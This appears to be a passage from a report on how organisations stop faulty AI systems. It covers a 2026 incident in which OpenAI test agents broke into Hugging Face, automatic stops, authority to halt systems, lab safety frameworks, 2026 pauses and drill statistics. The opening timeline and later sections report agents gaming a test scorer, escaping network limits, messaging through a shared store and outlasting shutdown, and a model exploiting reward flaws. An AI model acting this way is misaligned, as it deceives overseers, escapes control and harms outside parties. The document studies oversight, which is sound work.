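The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for ways to cheat on a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. The following sequence of events comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. Responders trace it to the test, and on-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required. |
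| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of a shared store of software components, and takes the store offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber-security tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which stops them. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the attack affected its data. |
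| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity in its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test from running. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that all work using the main model's family has been shut down. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version from that family still running and shuts it down. |

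For Hugging Face, the longest stage was execution. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. This was too slow to prevent serious damage, because the agents had gone from running code in one part of its systems to administrator-level access across several others in under 13 hours.

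The agents reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's working systems about 76 hours later. OpenAI's harm time was therefore roughly three days, but stopping the test took twelve days, about eleven of which were spent on detection.

Attribution took only about a day, partly by luck. OpenAI's investigators had found some Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after the attack, and the two companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the same sequence from a talk by OpenAI, but dates OpenAI's first enquiry to 16 July instead of 17 July.

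If response time is measured from 27 June, the decision stage looks more important. Staff had noticed unusual activity and knew which test was producing it, but let the test continue. The agents were using a different security flaw then, so stopping the test might only have postponed the break-in. But it was the same test, and the agents were already exchanging messages through the shared store. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also reports that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

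OpenAI also had trouble verifying that its interventions had worked. After it rebuilt the shared store on 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, which looked encouraging. Within about another day and a half, agents had reached the internet through it, so closing the known routes had not ruled out others. Similarly, the version that OpenAI found on 29 July was still running six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down.

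Accounts of the delay differ in where they start and stop counting. Perez counts four days from Hugging Face's disclosure to OpenAI's discovery of its role. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* counts five days from the disclosure to the public announcement, and Tom's Hardware counts about ten from the attack itself. All three counts are correct, but two companies could look very different on an index only because they chose different starting points.

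Independent researchers have scrutinised the response less than the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated how the agents behaved. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that worked across the whole test, then spent days trying to get the automated scorer to accept it. A company that reviewed its agents' logs once a day could easily have noticed the cheat only after the agents had finished developing it.

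According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an earlier start date of 26 June, but both periods end on 13 July, a week before OpenAI stopped the test. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but as an adviser to OpenAI. The dates from 19 July onwards, which matter most for timing the intervention, therefore rest mainly on OpenAI's own account.

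OpenAI has since set itself the goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI believes that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, which should have left plenty of time for both steps. But this claim covers only detection, and OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for. Staff also received an alert on 27 June, and the new rule would have helped then only if they had treated the activity as a reason to pause.

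Detection can take much longer. The online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June, and the access was discovered in August and reported on 10 September. Detection therefore took between 44 and 74 of the 84 days from access to report, depending on the date of discovery in August. A faster stop button would not have helped during that time, because nobody knew about the access.

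### Automatic stops and false stops

Because people cause so much of the delay, a company might let software stop an agent as soon as a monitor raises an alarm. For the retailer, this would remove the 20 minutes spent on attribution and decision. With a ten-second switch as well, the total would fall from 40 minutes to just over 18, well within the harm time of 30. Almost all of the remaining time would be detection and verification, so an even faster switch would hardly help.

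The Knight Capital case shows how valuable an automatic stop can be. The account in which the unwanted positions piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, so at the average rate they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies at one of its trading groups, but had not applied them to the router.

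The main drawback of automatic stops is false stops, which can be common even with a good monitor. Suppose the retailer's agent works through 10,000 sessions a month, of which 10 contain a serious fault. The monitor catches 99% of the faulty sessions and wrongly stops 1% of the sound ones. It will make about 10 justified stops and 100 false ones.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what each kind of stop is worth. Let π be the share of sessions with a fault, s the share of faults that the monitor catches, and f the share of sound sessions that it wrongly stops. B is the damage avoided by stopping a faulty session at once instead of waiting for people to act, and C is the cost of a false stop. Automatic stopping is worthwhile if

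π × s × B > (1 − π) × f × C

With the retailer's numbers, B has to be about ten times C to justify automatic stopping. An automatic stop halts the agent nearly 22 minutes sooner than staff would, which avoids losses of about €2,200. If a false stop costs €40 in staff time, automatic stopping is clearly worthwhile. If a false stop with the same monitor and switch costs €500, because it is the week after Christmas and hundreds of customers are waiting for refunds, the retailer would do better to let a person decide.

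Real monitors may produce a larger share of false alarms than this one. In the arrangement that Carlucci and colleagues piece together from AI companies' publications, an AI monitor flags sessions and a later stage filters out the large majority of those flags. If every flag from the first monitor stopped an agent, most stops would interrupt sessions that the later stage would have cleared. OpenAI reports that a review system it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the sessions it tested, but it gives no matching figure for harmless actions, so we can't tell whether the system distinguishes between the two or simply flags many of both.

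A false stop can do damage. Carlucci and colleagues count shutting down a system that is working normally as an unsafe command, and warn that interrupting a multi-step operation halfway through can leave it in a corrupted state. False stops may also slow the response to real faults, because staff who have seen many harmless alarms respond less readily to the next one, and companies tend to remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. If a company automates its stops after a bad incident, its employees could loosen or disable most of them within a year.

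The automatic response could be a rate limit instead of a full stop. Suppose the retailer's monitor slows the agent from 40 actions a minute to 2 when it raises the alarm at minute 12, and leaves the rest to people. The agent takes 480 actions before the alarm and 56 in the remaining 28 minutes, for a total of 536 instead of 1,600. The intervention still takes 40 minutes, but the harm time is much longer because losses build up more slowly. If the alarm was false, some customers get their refunds half an hour late.

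Another approach is to alert staff first and stop the system automatically only if they don't respond. OpenAI is working on a mechanism that ends a test if the staff it alerts don't answer within a short time. This approach should have the most effect on the slowest interventions, which are hard to see in averages. The competitor that took three hours on its ten bad nights could set its system to stop after 15 minutes without an answer. Its other 90 interventions would take as long as before, and false alarms would stop the system only when nobody was there to dismiss them.

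## Who may order a stop, and whether they will

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff could have ended the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in two weeks later, but they let it run. A company with a working switch may still leave a faulty system running. Staff may be unsure who is allowed to use the switch, the evidence may look too weak to justify stopping the system, or the person who could act may fear the consequences.

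### Authority, evidence and protection

*The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance*, written by Adobe's head of AI and data governance and published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, argues that most large companies could not name the person who may shut a model down, although they have built model registers, dashboards and risk councils. Ethics officers and governance councils can usually only advise, and the decision rests with a manager whose main job is to ship products and meet revenue targets. Adobe gives every AI system a named owner. It also has a steering committee that reports to its trust and security organisation, so that the person who can refuse doesn't work for the person who gains from going ahead. The article cites no survey to support its claim about other companies and gives no example of a system that Adobe has stopped this way.

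For the wholesaler's payment agent, a rule that "the finance director may suspend it" needs more detail to be usable. It would also have to name a deputy for every hour of the week and state how much disruption that person may cause without asking anyone. It would specify in advance what evidence is enough to justify a stop, such as two payments within an hour to accounts missing from the supplier register. Otherwise, a clerk has to persuade someone that a stop is justified while the agent continues to make payments.

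Protection matters because the person deciding and the company face different costs. Let P be the probability that the agent is faulty, given what the clerk can see. L is the loss that a stop would prevent if there is a fault, and C is the cost of a needless stop. The company gains from a stop when P × L is greater than (1 − P) × C, or

P > C / (C + L)

If C is €1,000 and L is €19,000, the company should want the clerk to stop the agent once the probability of a fault exceeds 5%. But the clerk also weighs k, the personal trouble that follows a needless stop, against b, the personal trouble that follows a missed fault, and will tend to act only when P > k / (k + b). If needless stops bring a reprimand and missed faults are usually blamed on the software supplier, k might be four times b. The clerk then waits until the probability reaches 80%. When it is between 5% and 80%, the clerk leaves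 the agent running even though the company should want it stopped.

A promise not to punish needless stops made in good faith lowers k. A default such as OpenAI's new 30-minute rule also lowers it, because an employee who pauses is following instructions and one who doesn't has to explain why. Legal protection mostly covers reporting risks rather than stopping a system. Perez notes that California and Connecticut now bar developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report catastrophic risks. An engineer who halts a profitable service on a wrong guess may be no better protected than before, because they have not reported anything.

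### Can anyone measure willingness?

A sceptic would argue that a company's willingness to stop a system can be observed only after the event. Little is at stake when a company stops a system in a rehearsal or promises to stop one. The decisions that matter most are rare, and a company may face only one in ten years. A firm that once switched off a minor chatbot may behave quite differently when the faulty system brings in half its revenue.

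I think this is right about the largest stops. No index could credibly give a percentage for the chance that a developer would withdraw its main product. Smaller decisions are much more common, though, and for each request to stop a system, a company can record the evidence at the time, who decided, how long the decision took, what the stop would have cost, and what happened afterwards to the person who asked.

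Suppose a company receives 40 requests in a year to stop an AI system and grants 30. Eight of the 40 concern products earning more than €100,000 a day, and the company grants only one of those, compared with 29 of the other 32. Its approval rate therefore falls from 91% to 13% when stopping is expensive. An auditor would learn far more from these two rates than from the overall 75%, although somebody would still have to check how many refusals turned out to be correct. The record would also miss requests that employees never made because they expected a refusal.

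### What stopped 241 harmful systems

The broadest evidence on who stops AI systems is Perez's study of the AI Incident Database (version of 4 October 2026). The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to code. Each model worked from a summary and up to eight reports per incident, without seeing the other's answers. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. Where the models disagreed, he decided the case himself or applied rules registered in advance.

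By his count, nobody and nothing stopped the system in 972 of the incidents. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| Private decision, such as a developer withdrawing a product | 76 | 32% |
| Order from an agency or government | 58 | 24% |
| Court order | 41 | 17% |
| Cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| Technical cut-off built into the system | 32 | 13% |

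Companies, regulators and courts have all ordered stops. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its release in 2016 because of its racist output, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. An institution made the decision in about seven stops out of eight. In the other 32, a mechanism inside the system cut it off in real time. That count is probably too low, since successful stops often go unreported. Switches still matter when an institution decides, since Microsoft also needed some technical means of taking Tay offline.

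### When nobody stopped the system

Perez also asked whether a stop would have been feasible in the 972 incidents without one. In 340, somebody had a switch or a legal power that could have stopped the system but did not use it. In 506, a means of stopping the system existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it. In the other 126, a stop would have required technology that had not yet been built. He found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle.

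His example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. American courts used it for years in bail and sentencing decisions although researchers had documented its racial skew, and no institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it. His example of missing technology is a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. The car's cameras did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and hazard detection good enough to stop the car in time did not yet exist.

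The 340 unused stops can't serve as a count of unwillingness because they may include operators who never noticed the harm as well as those who noticed it and carried on. Unwillingness may also be common among the 506. If an operator could have shut down its own system but had no legal duty to do so, one coder might reasonably call that stop available and another might call it absent because nobody could compel it. The two models disagreed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents, and where no other rule applied, Perez counted the stop as available. A measure for organisations should therefore record separately whether an organisation's own staff may stop the system and whether an outsider can make them, since his categories partly merge the two.

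The balance between authority and technology reverses when the harm is physical or the system is an agent.

| Among the 632 incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System is not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
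| System assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| System is an agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

This may suggest that the wholesaler should worry about the switch before the chain of command, but the data include far too few software agents to support that conclusion for software that pays invoices. Only 6 of the 30 agents that lacked the technology were software agents, while 15 were vehicles and 8 were robots. The physical harms are also a mixed group, as 18 of the 51 technical gaps involve chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

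Agents were also stopped more often than other systems (in 32% of incidents, against 18%), and the difference remains after adjusting for the type of harm. Perez leaves open whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous machines or because such machines are more dangerous.

### How far the counts can be trusted

The database contains only reported incidents, and half of them date from 2024 or later. People may be less likely to report a miscalculated benefit payment than a deepfake, so the mix of harms in the database is weak evidence about AI in general.

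The coding is a larger worry. The two models agreed on 91% of incidents about whether AI was central to the harm, on 80% about what stopped the system, and on 60% about whether a stop was feasible. Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and runs from 0 for agreement no better than chance to 1 for perfect agreement, with negative values for anything worse than chance. Perez reports 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions. On what stopped the system, coders guessing in the same proportions would have agreed about 63% of the time, so the models covered a little under half the distance from there to perfect agreement. Kappa is harsh when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Still, Perez's last pilot had reached 0.77 on that question, which suggests that his rules worked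 less well on the full range of incidents.

He then re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding in 5. He had deliberately picked hard cases, so this is not an error rate for the whole set, but it shows that both models can make the same mistake. It is also difficult to distinguish a stop from a late reaction. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018 after a pedestrian's death as a stop, but not a shopping mall's decision to take its security robots off patrol days after one had hit a small child.

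The finding that most of the systems are not stopped still holds. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% had no stop, and resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the overall share with no stop from 80% to 86%.

The finding that authority is usually what's missing is much weaker, because it depends on a convention. Perez's rules automatically classify deepfakes and similar AI-generated content as legal gaps, on the ground that the main thing missing is a duty to take the material down. He acknowledges that reliable screening of such content is not technically feasible either, and that some readers would therefore call many of these gaps technical. His own check reverses the rule only in the 78 cases where it settled a disagreement, which lowers the share missing authority from 80% to 77% or 68%, depending on how those cases are reclassified. But Claude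 cited the rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Without those 331, the share is 58%. If all of them counted as technical gaps, it would be 28%. The convention affects the reversal for physical harms and agents much less, because deepfakes are rare there, but the numbers are small.

### What the laboratories have promised

Perez finds that no safety framework from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind provides for halting a model that is already running. This finding could go out of date quickly, since Anthropic alone has issued five versions of its framework in 2026.

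Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out decision rights fairly clearly. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting development and deployment plans. The board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. By the standard of Adobe's governance head, the weak point is that one of the two decision-makers also runs the business.

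The promise to stop depends on what competitors are doing. Perez notes that in two of the policy's three scenarios, Anthropic commits to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". In one of these, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could do the work of its whole research staff or that dramatically speeds up AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. That commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In cases outside all three scenarios, the company still "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". Pausing deployment could include taking a live model out of service, but Anthropic specifies no trigger, deadline or procedure for such a pause, and Perez is right that this wording doesn't amount to a provision for halting a running model.

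OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as quoted by Perez, commits the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards for that level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder describes this exception more cautiously, as an option to adjust requirements provided that overall risk doesn't increase. In August 2026 the company announced a revision that, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, will bring its safeguards together across training and deployment.

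The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, comes closer to covering a live model. OpenAI wrote it to meet Californian and European rules, and Perez did not examine it. It lists the inability to shut down a model among the risks of losing control, and describes response teams that "take action to mitigate and contain incidents" if necessary. Containing an incident could well mean halting a model in service. The framework does not state who may order a halt or how quickly it must happen, but it refers to a separate incident response plan that may state both.

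Perez examined version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 2026. The company's only response to an unacceptable risk is to withhold deployment, which it describes as a judgement made before release.

These promises mostly apply before release, when stopping is least disruptive. They also rely on the developer for most of the evidence. Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments and may be capable of obscuring what they find. It recommends "very high evidentiary standards" for that situation. Perez objects that a high standard is a poor defence against a system that can tamper with the evidence. If that happened, an officer with full authority to stop a model could see no reason to stop it.

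### What they paused in 2026

The laboratories halted work several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the first of the company's larger pauses to the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating for cyber-security. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing for deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. That run started on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

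OpenAI ordered a broader pause in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run evaded a network filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, so the pause went beyond training, but it is unclear from the wording whether it affected customers. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

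On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own. It had halted cyber-security evaluations by outside parties and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Perez points out that the same post revealed two earlier delays, which Anthropic had not announced at the time. In February, it had rolled back the training of a model, Mythos Preview, after finding that the model earned rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring. In April, it had frozen the environments it used for production training.

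| What stopped | Cases in 2026 | Who felt it first |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic in February, April and summer; OpenAI in August and September | The company's researchers |
| Evaluation and internal use | OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August and its September pause; Anthropic's cyber-security evaluations | Researchers and outside testers |
| Release of a new model | GPT-5.6, delayed at the government's request; GPT-6.1 Astra | Customers waiting for it |
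| Service to existing customers | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, withdrawn after a government order | Everyone using it |

In the one clear case of a laboratory withdrawing a leading model from its users, a government ordered the withdrawal. The voluntary pauses show that leaders at both companies can halt expensive work and accept a delay, but they are weak evidence that either company would withdraw a model customers already depend on. Companies do sometimes suspend a live service voluntarily, as Waymo did during the San Francisco power cut and xAI did when Grok began posting antisemitic messages, but in both cases the trouble was already public.

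Some critics doubt that the pauses show even this much. The Indian Express (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks told the laboratories to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was purely altruistic. The AI researcher Eli David claimed that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to save on training costs and delay the financial disclosures required for a stock-market listing. He was guessing at motives, and a two-week halt would save little. But the critics' reasoning is sound, because a pause is evidence of willingness only to the extent that the company gives something up, and a pause that saves money or wins good publicity is weaker evidence.

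By that test, Anthropic's unannounced delays in February and April may be better evidence than anything either company announced in August, because Anthropic got no praise for them at the time. A count of pauses compiled by outsiders in May would have missed both, and an index that credited announced pauses would reward publicity. A company could instead record each pause when it begins and let an auditor see the record later.

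Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that most laboratories have some way to shut down their systems, but that lawmakers may need to require one. The security researcher Gary McGraw distrusts the companies' proposal to let outside evaluators work inside them, and compares it to asking members of a cult to report on the cult. He wants regulators to make the companies disclose their training data and test methods instead. Under either measure, outsiders would no longer have to trust that companies are willing to stop their systems.

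### Revenue, rivals and users

The formula for the clerk's decision also shows how dependence on the agent makes people less willing to stop it. In the agent's first month, the clerks who used to pay invoices still work at the wholesaler, and a needless pause costs €1,000 in overtime. A year later they have left, and the same pause costs €6,000 because the wholesaler must hire temporary staff and pay late fees, and suppliers hold back deliveries. If a real fault would still lose the wholesaler €19,000, the probability of a fault needed to justify a stop has risen from 5% to 24%. The managers are as careful as before and the switch works as well, but they will now rightly let the agent run through alarms that would once have led them to stop it.

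A developer that stops its model also risks losing ground to rivals. Anthropic defends its conditional promises by arguing that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this has not yet happened. The argument has some force for a long halt in training, though it also suits a company that would rather not halt. It is less persuasive for a live model with a dangerous fault, where a withdrawal might last only days, although customers could still switch to another company's model in that time.

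Users can press a company to bring back a system it has withdrawn. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many people complained. OpenAI removed the model as a product decision, not a safety stop, but the complaints came from people attached to a model that the company had found too flattering a few months earlier. A company withdrawing such a model for safety reasons could expect the same reaction.

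An organisation can keep these costs down by preparing for pauses. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a defined minimum service while an AI system is off, enough to triage patients or authorise payments. The wholesaler could do this on a small scale by keeping two clerks practised in the work, with a list of the suppliers who must be paid within the week. If that cut the cost of a needless pause from €6,000 back to €2,000, a suspicion of about 10% would again justify one. An auditor can also ask each year what a one-day pause would cost, and a steep rise would be an early sign that the company is becoming less likely to stop the system.

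## Testing the capability: drills, live exercises and what a passed test proves

The wholesaler claims that it can pause its payment agent within 15 minutes of the first wrong payment at least 95% of the time. An auditor could check this by reading documents, by talking staff through an imaginary fault, or by causing a real fault and timing the response. The first two tests are cheaper, but they mostly leave out the people who would have to notice that something was wrong.

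### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

| Test | What happens | Parts of the definition it tests | Rough cost to the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | An auditor reads the manual, the contracts and the list of systems | Whether the claim states a system, intervention, scope, time limit and conditions, and whether somebody has authority | A day or two of the auditor's time |
| Table-top exercise | Staff talk through an invented fault in a meeting room | Who would decide, on what evidence and with whom absent; foreseeable harm from the stop | Half a day for about six people |
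| Technical test on a copy | Engineers pause a duplicate of the agent that is connected to a dummy bank | The intervention itself, its execution time and the reliability of the mechanism | A few weeks to build the copy, then minutes for each test |
| Announced live drill | Staff pause the real agent at an agreed time | Real coverage, execution and verification times, harm from the stop | An hour or two without automatic payments |
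| Unannounced live drill with a planted fault | A controller causes a harmless fault in the real agent and tells almost nobody | All five stages of intervention time, the harm, and success under the chosen conditions | The same, plus weeks of planning, night work and some risk of a real loss |

The costs are guesses for a company of this size. Each test can find problems that the weaker ones miss. A document review would show that nobody deputises for the finance director. In a tabletop exercise, someone from payroll might point out that cancelling the bank key would also stop the wages. A test on a copy could reveal that the cloud service restarts the agent from its saved queue. An announced drill might show that the pause command reaches only ten of the twelve processes, because engineers added two after building the copy. Only an unannounced drill would reveal that nobody looks at the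 alerts on a Saturday night.

A weaker test, such as one on a copy of the system, can still use harsher conditions than a live test. Engineers can cut the power to the copy in the middle of a payment, or send it ten times the usual number of invoices, which nobody would try on the live system. The quicker tests are also worth doing first, because an unannounced drill takes weeks to plan. If the drill fails because the wholesaler's manual contains an old telephone number, an auditor could have found the problem in an afternoon.

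### A drill for the payment agent

The planted fault has to look real to the staff without costing any money. The wholesaler could open a bank account in its own name, leave it out of the supplier register, and have a controller make the agent's payment tool send payments to it.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Trigger | At 9.40pm on a Saturday, the payment tool starts sending extra orders of €200 to €4,000 to the test account, at a rate of 25 an hour |
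| Who knows | The controller, who works outside the finance department; one board member; a contact at the bank |
| Who responds | Whoever is on duty, with the finance director's telephone switched off |
| Clock | Starts when the bank receives the first wrong order, by the bank's own time stamp; the controller notes when each of the five stages ends |
| Pass criteria | Within 15 minutes, staff have paused all twelve processes and confirmed with the bank that orders have stopped. No order arrives in the next 24 hours, during which the controller sends a new invoice, runs a scheduled job and restarts the server. A test wage payment goes through. After the restart, the agent pays no supplier twice |
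| Abort | If nobody has reacted after 60 minutes, or if a real payment goes wrong, the controller removes the fault and records a failure |
| Evidence kept | The bank's list of orders; the processes running on every machine before and after; telephone records and messages; the agent's version and logs; a note of who knew and which conditions applied |

The fault is in the payment tool because a fake invoice might not fool the agent, and then there would be nothing to stop.

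An aborted drill should stay in the results as "more than 60 minutes". If the wholesaler dropped aborted drills because they had no finishing time, the average would improve every time nobody answered. The controller should also tell the auditor the date of each drill beforehand, so that the company cannot leave out the bad ones.

On other nights, the controller could send something odd but legitimate, such as an invoice from a known supplier that has properly registered a new account. The share of these cases in which staff pause the agent would be the rate of false stops.

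If drills are frequent, staff may start to assume that a real fault is only another test. The wholesaler needs a rule that staff treat every fault as real until the controller tells them it was a test. The controller should tell them this only after they have finished responding.

### How much a run of passes proves

Suppose the wholesaler would fail a share f of such drills in the long run. The chance that it passes n independent drills in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of f at which this chance is exactly 5%:

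f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When every test has been passed, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 22% after 12 passes, 5% after 59 and 1% after 299. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of passes gives nearly the same bound for more than about 30 passes.

To support its claim that it succeeds 95 times in 100, the wholesaler therefore needs 59 passes without a failure. Allowing for one failure raises the number to 93 drills. The company has to choose the number in advance, because if it keeps drilling until the results look good, it will often get such results eventually. At one drill a quarter, 59 drills take almost 15 years, by which time the company will have replaced the agent several times.

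A company could bound its failure rate faster by testing the people and the mechanism separately. Once a week, at a random hour, the controller sends the person on duty a realistic alert and checks whether they order a stop within ten minutes. After 59 weeks without a failure, the upper bound on the people's failure rate is 5%, with 95% confidence. Engineers can run the pause command 299 times on a copy of the system in a few days, each time with a five-minute limit. If every run succeeds, the bound for the mechanism is 1% at the same confidence. The chance that one or the other fails is then at most about 6%, but with 90% confidence. Separate tests miss failures that occur between the decision and the command, such as when a clerk correctly decides to stop the system but doesn't have the password. They also assume that an alert goes out at all. The company would still need a few full drills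 to look for these problems.

All these figures assume that the drills are independent, but repeated drills of one scenario are not. Staff remember which signs revealed the fault last time. More seriously, a weakness that the scenario doesn't test stays hidden however often the company repeats it. Suppose ten kinds of fault are equally common, and the wholesaler handles nine perfectly but always fails on the tenth, in which an attacker has also taken over the account that pauses the agent. It would pass 59 drills that all used duplicate payments, and the formula would put its failure rate below 5% when the true rate is 10%. If the controller had picked one of the ten kinds at random each time, the wholesaler would have had about a 0.2% chance of passing all 59.

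Survey statisticians use a correction for data that come in similar groups. If a company runs n drills, with m drills of each scenario, they are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent drills, where ρ runs from 0, if results within a scenario are unrelated, to 1, if they are always the same. With ρ at 0.5, 60 drills made up of five scenarios repeated 12 times are worth about nine, and the bound rises from 5% to about 28%. Nobody can estimate ρ from an unbroken run of passes, so the company has to assume a value. But unless ρ is close to zero, a new scenario is worth much more than another repetition of an old one.

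### How long a pass stays valid

Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agent at each site where someone can halt it. This raises the question of how often to check that capacity, because a switch that worked in March may not work in September.

Process plants have had this problem for a long time. An emergency valve may sit idle for years, and if it rusts shut, nobody notices until they need it. Engineers therefore operate such equipment at fixed intervals to find hidden failures, which IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, calls proof testing. Let λ be the rate of hidden failures and T the interval between tests. The chance that the valve fails during an interval is about λT, and it then stays broken for half the interval on average, until the next test. The share of time for which it is broken, and so the average probability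 of failure on demand, is about

λT / 2

At 0.1 failures a year, testing once a year gives a 5% probability of failure when needed, and testing every quarter gives 1.25%. Both fall into the lowest of the standard's four grades for equipment that rarely has to act, which covers 1% to 10%. The wholesaler's claim of 95% would therefore be modest by chemical plant standards.

This model fits an AI agent only partly, because software doesn't wear out. A pause command breaks when something around it changes, for example when engineers update the agent or a password expires. Suppose the wholesaler updates its agent every two weeks, and each update has a 0.4% chance of breaking the pause command. That again gives about 0.1 failures a year. But if engineers test the command within an hour of every update, it is broken for only about 0.001% of the time, against 1.25% with quarterly tests. A company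 should therefore test after each change it knows about, and also test on a regular schedule to catch changes it may not hear about, such as a new rule at the bank.

The basic formula also assumes that a test finds every hidden failure. If a share u escapes the routine test and stays hidden until a complete test, at intervals of L, the probability becomes

(1 − u) × λT / 2 + u × λL / 2

Suppose the quarterly test leaves out the bank and the on-call staff, who account for 30% of failures, and the wholesaler runs a full drill only every three years. The probability is then 5.4%, slightly worse than with one full drill a year and no quarterly tests.

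People fit the model least well. Unlike valves, they forget their training and leave for other jobs, so they are probably at their best just after a drill and get worse until the next one. Tests can also do damage, for instance when an engineer silences an alarm for a drill and forgets to switch it back on. The formula also assumes that emergencies arrive at random, but an attacker can disable the pause command before sending the first false payment. The command then fails every time it is needed, however recently somebody tested it.

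### Kill functions in trading firms

Financial regulators have required something close to this capability for years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", meaning that they can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they are connected to. A firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, and be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading. Compliance staff must at all times be able to reach someone with access to the kill function.

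The checks sit at several points on the ladder:

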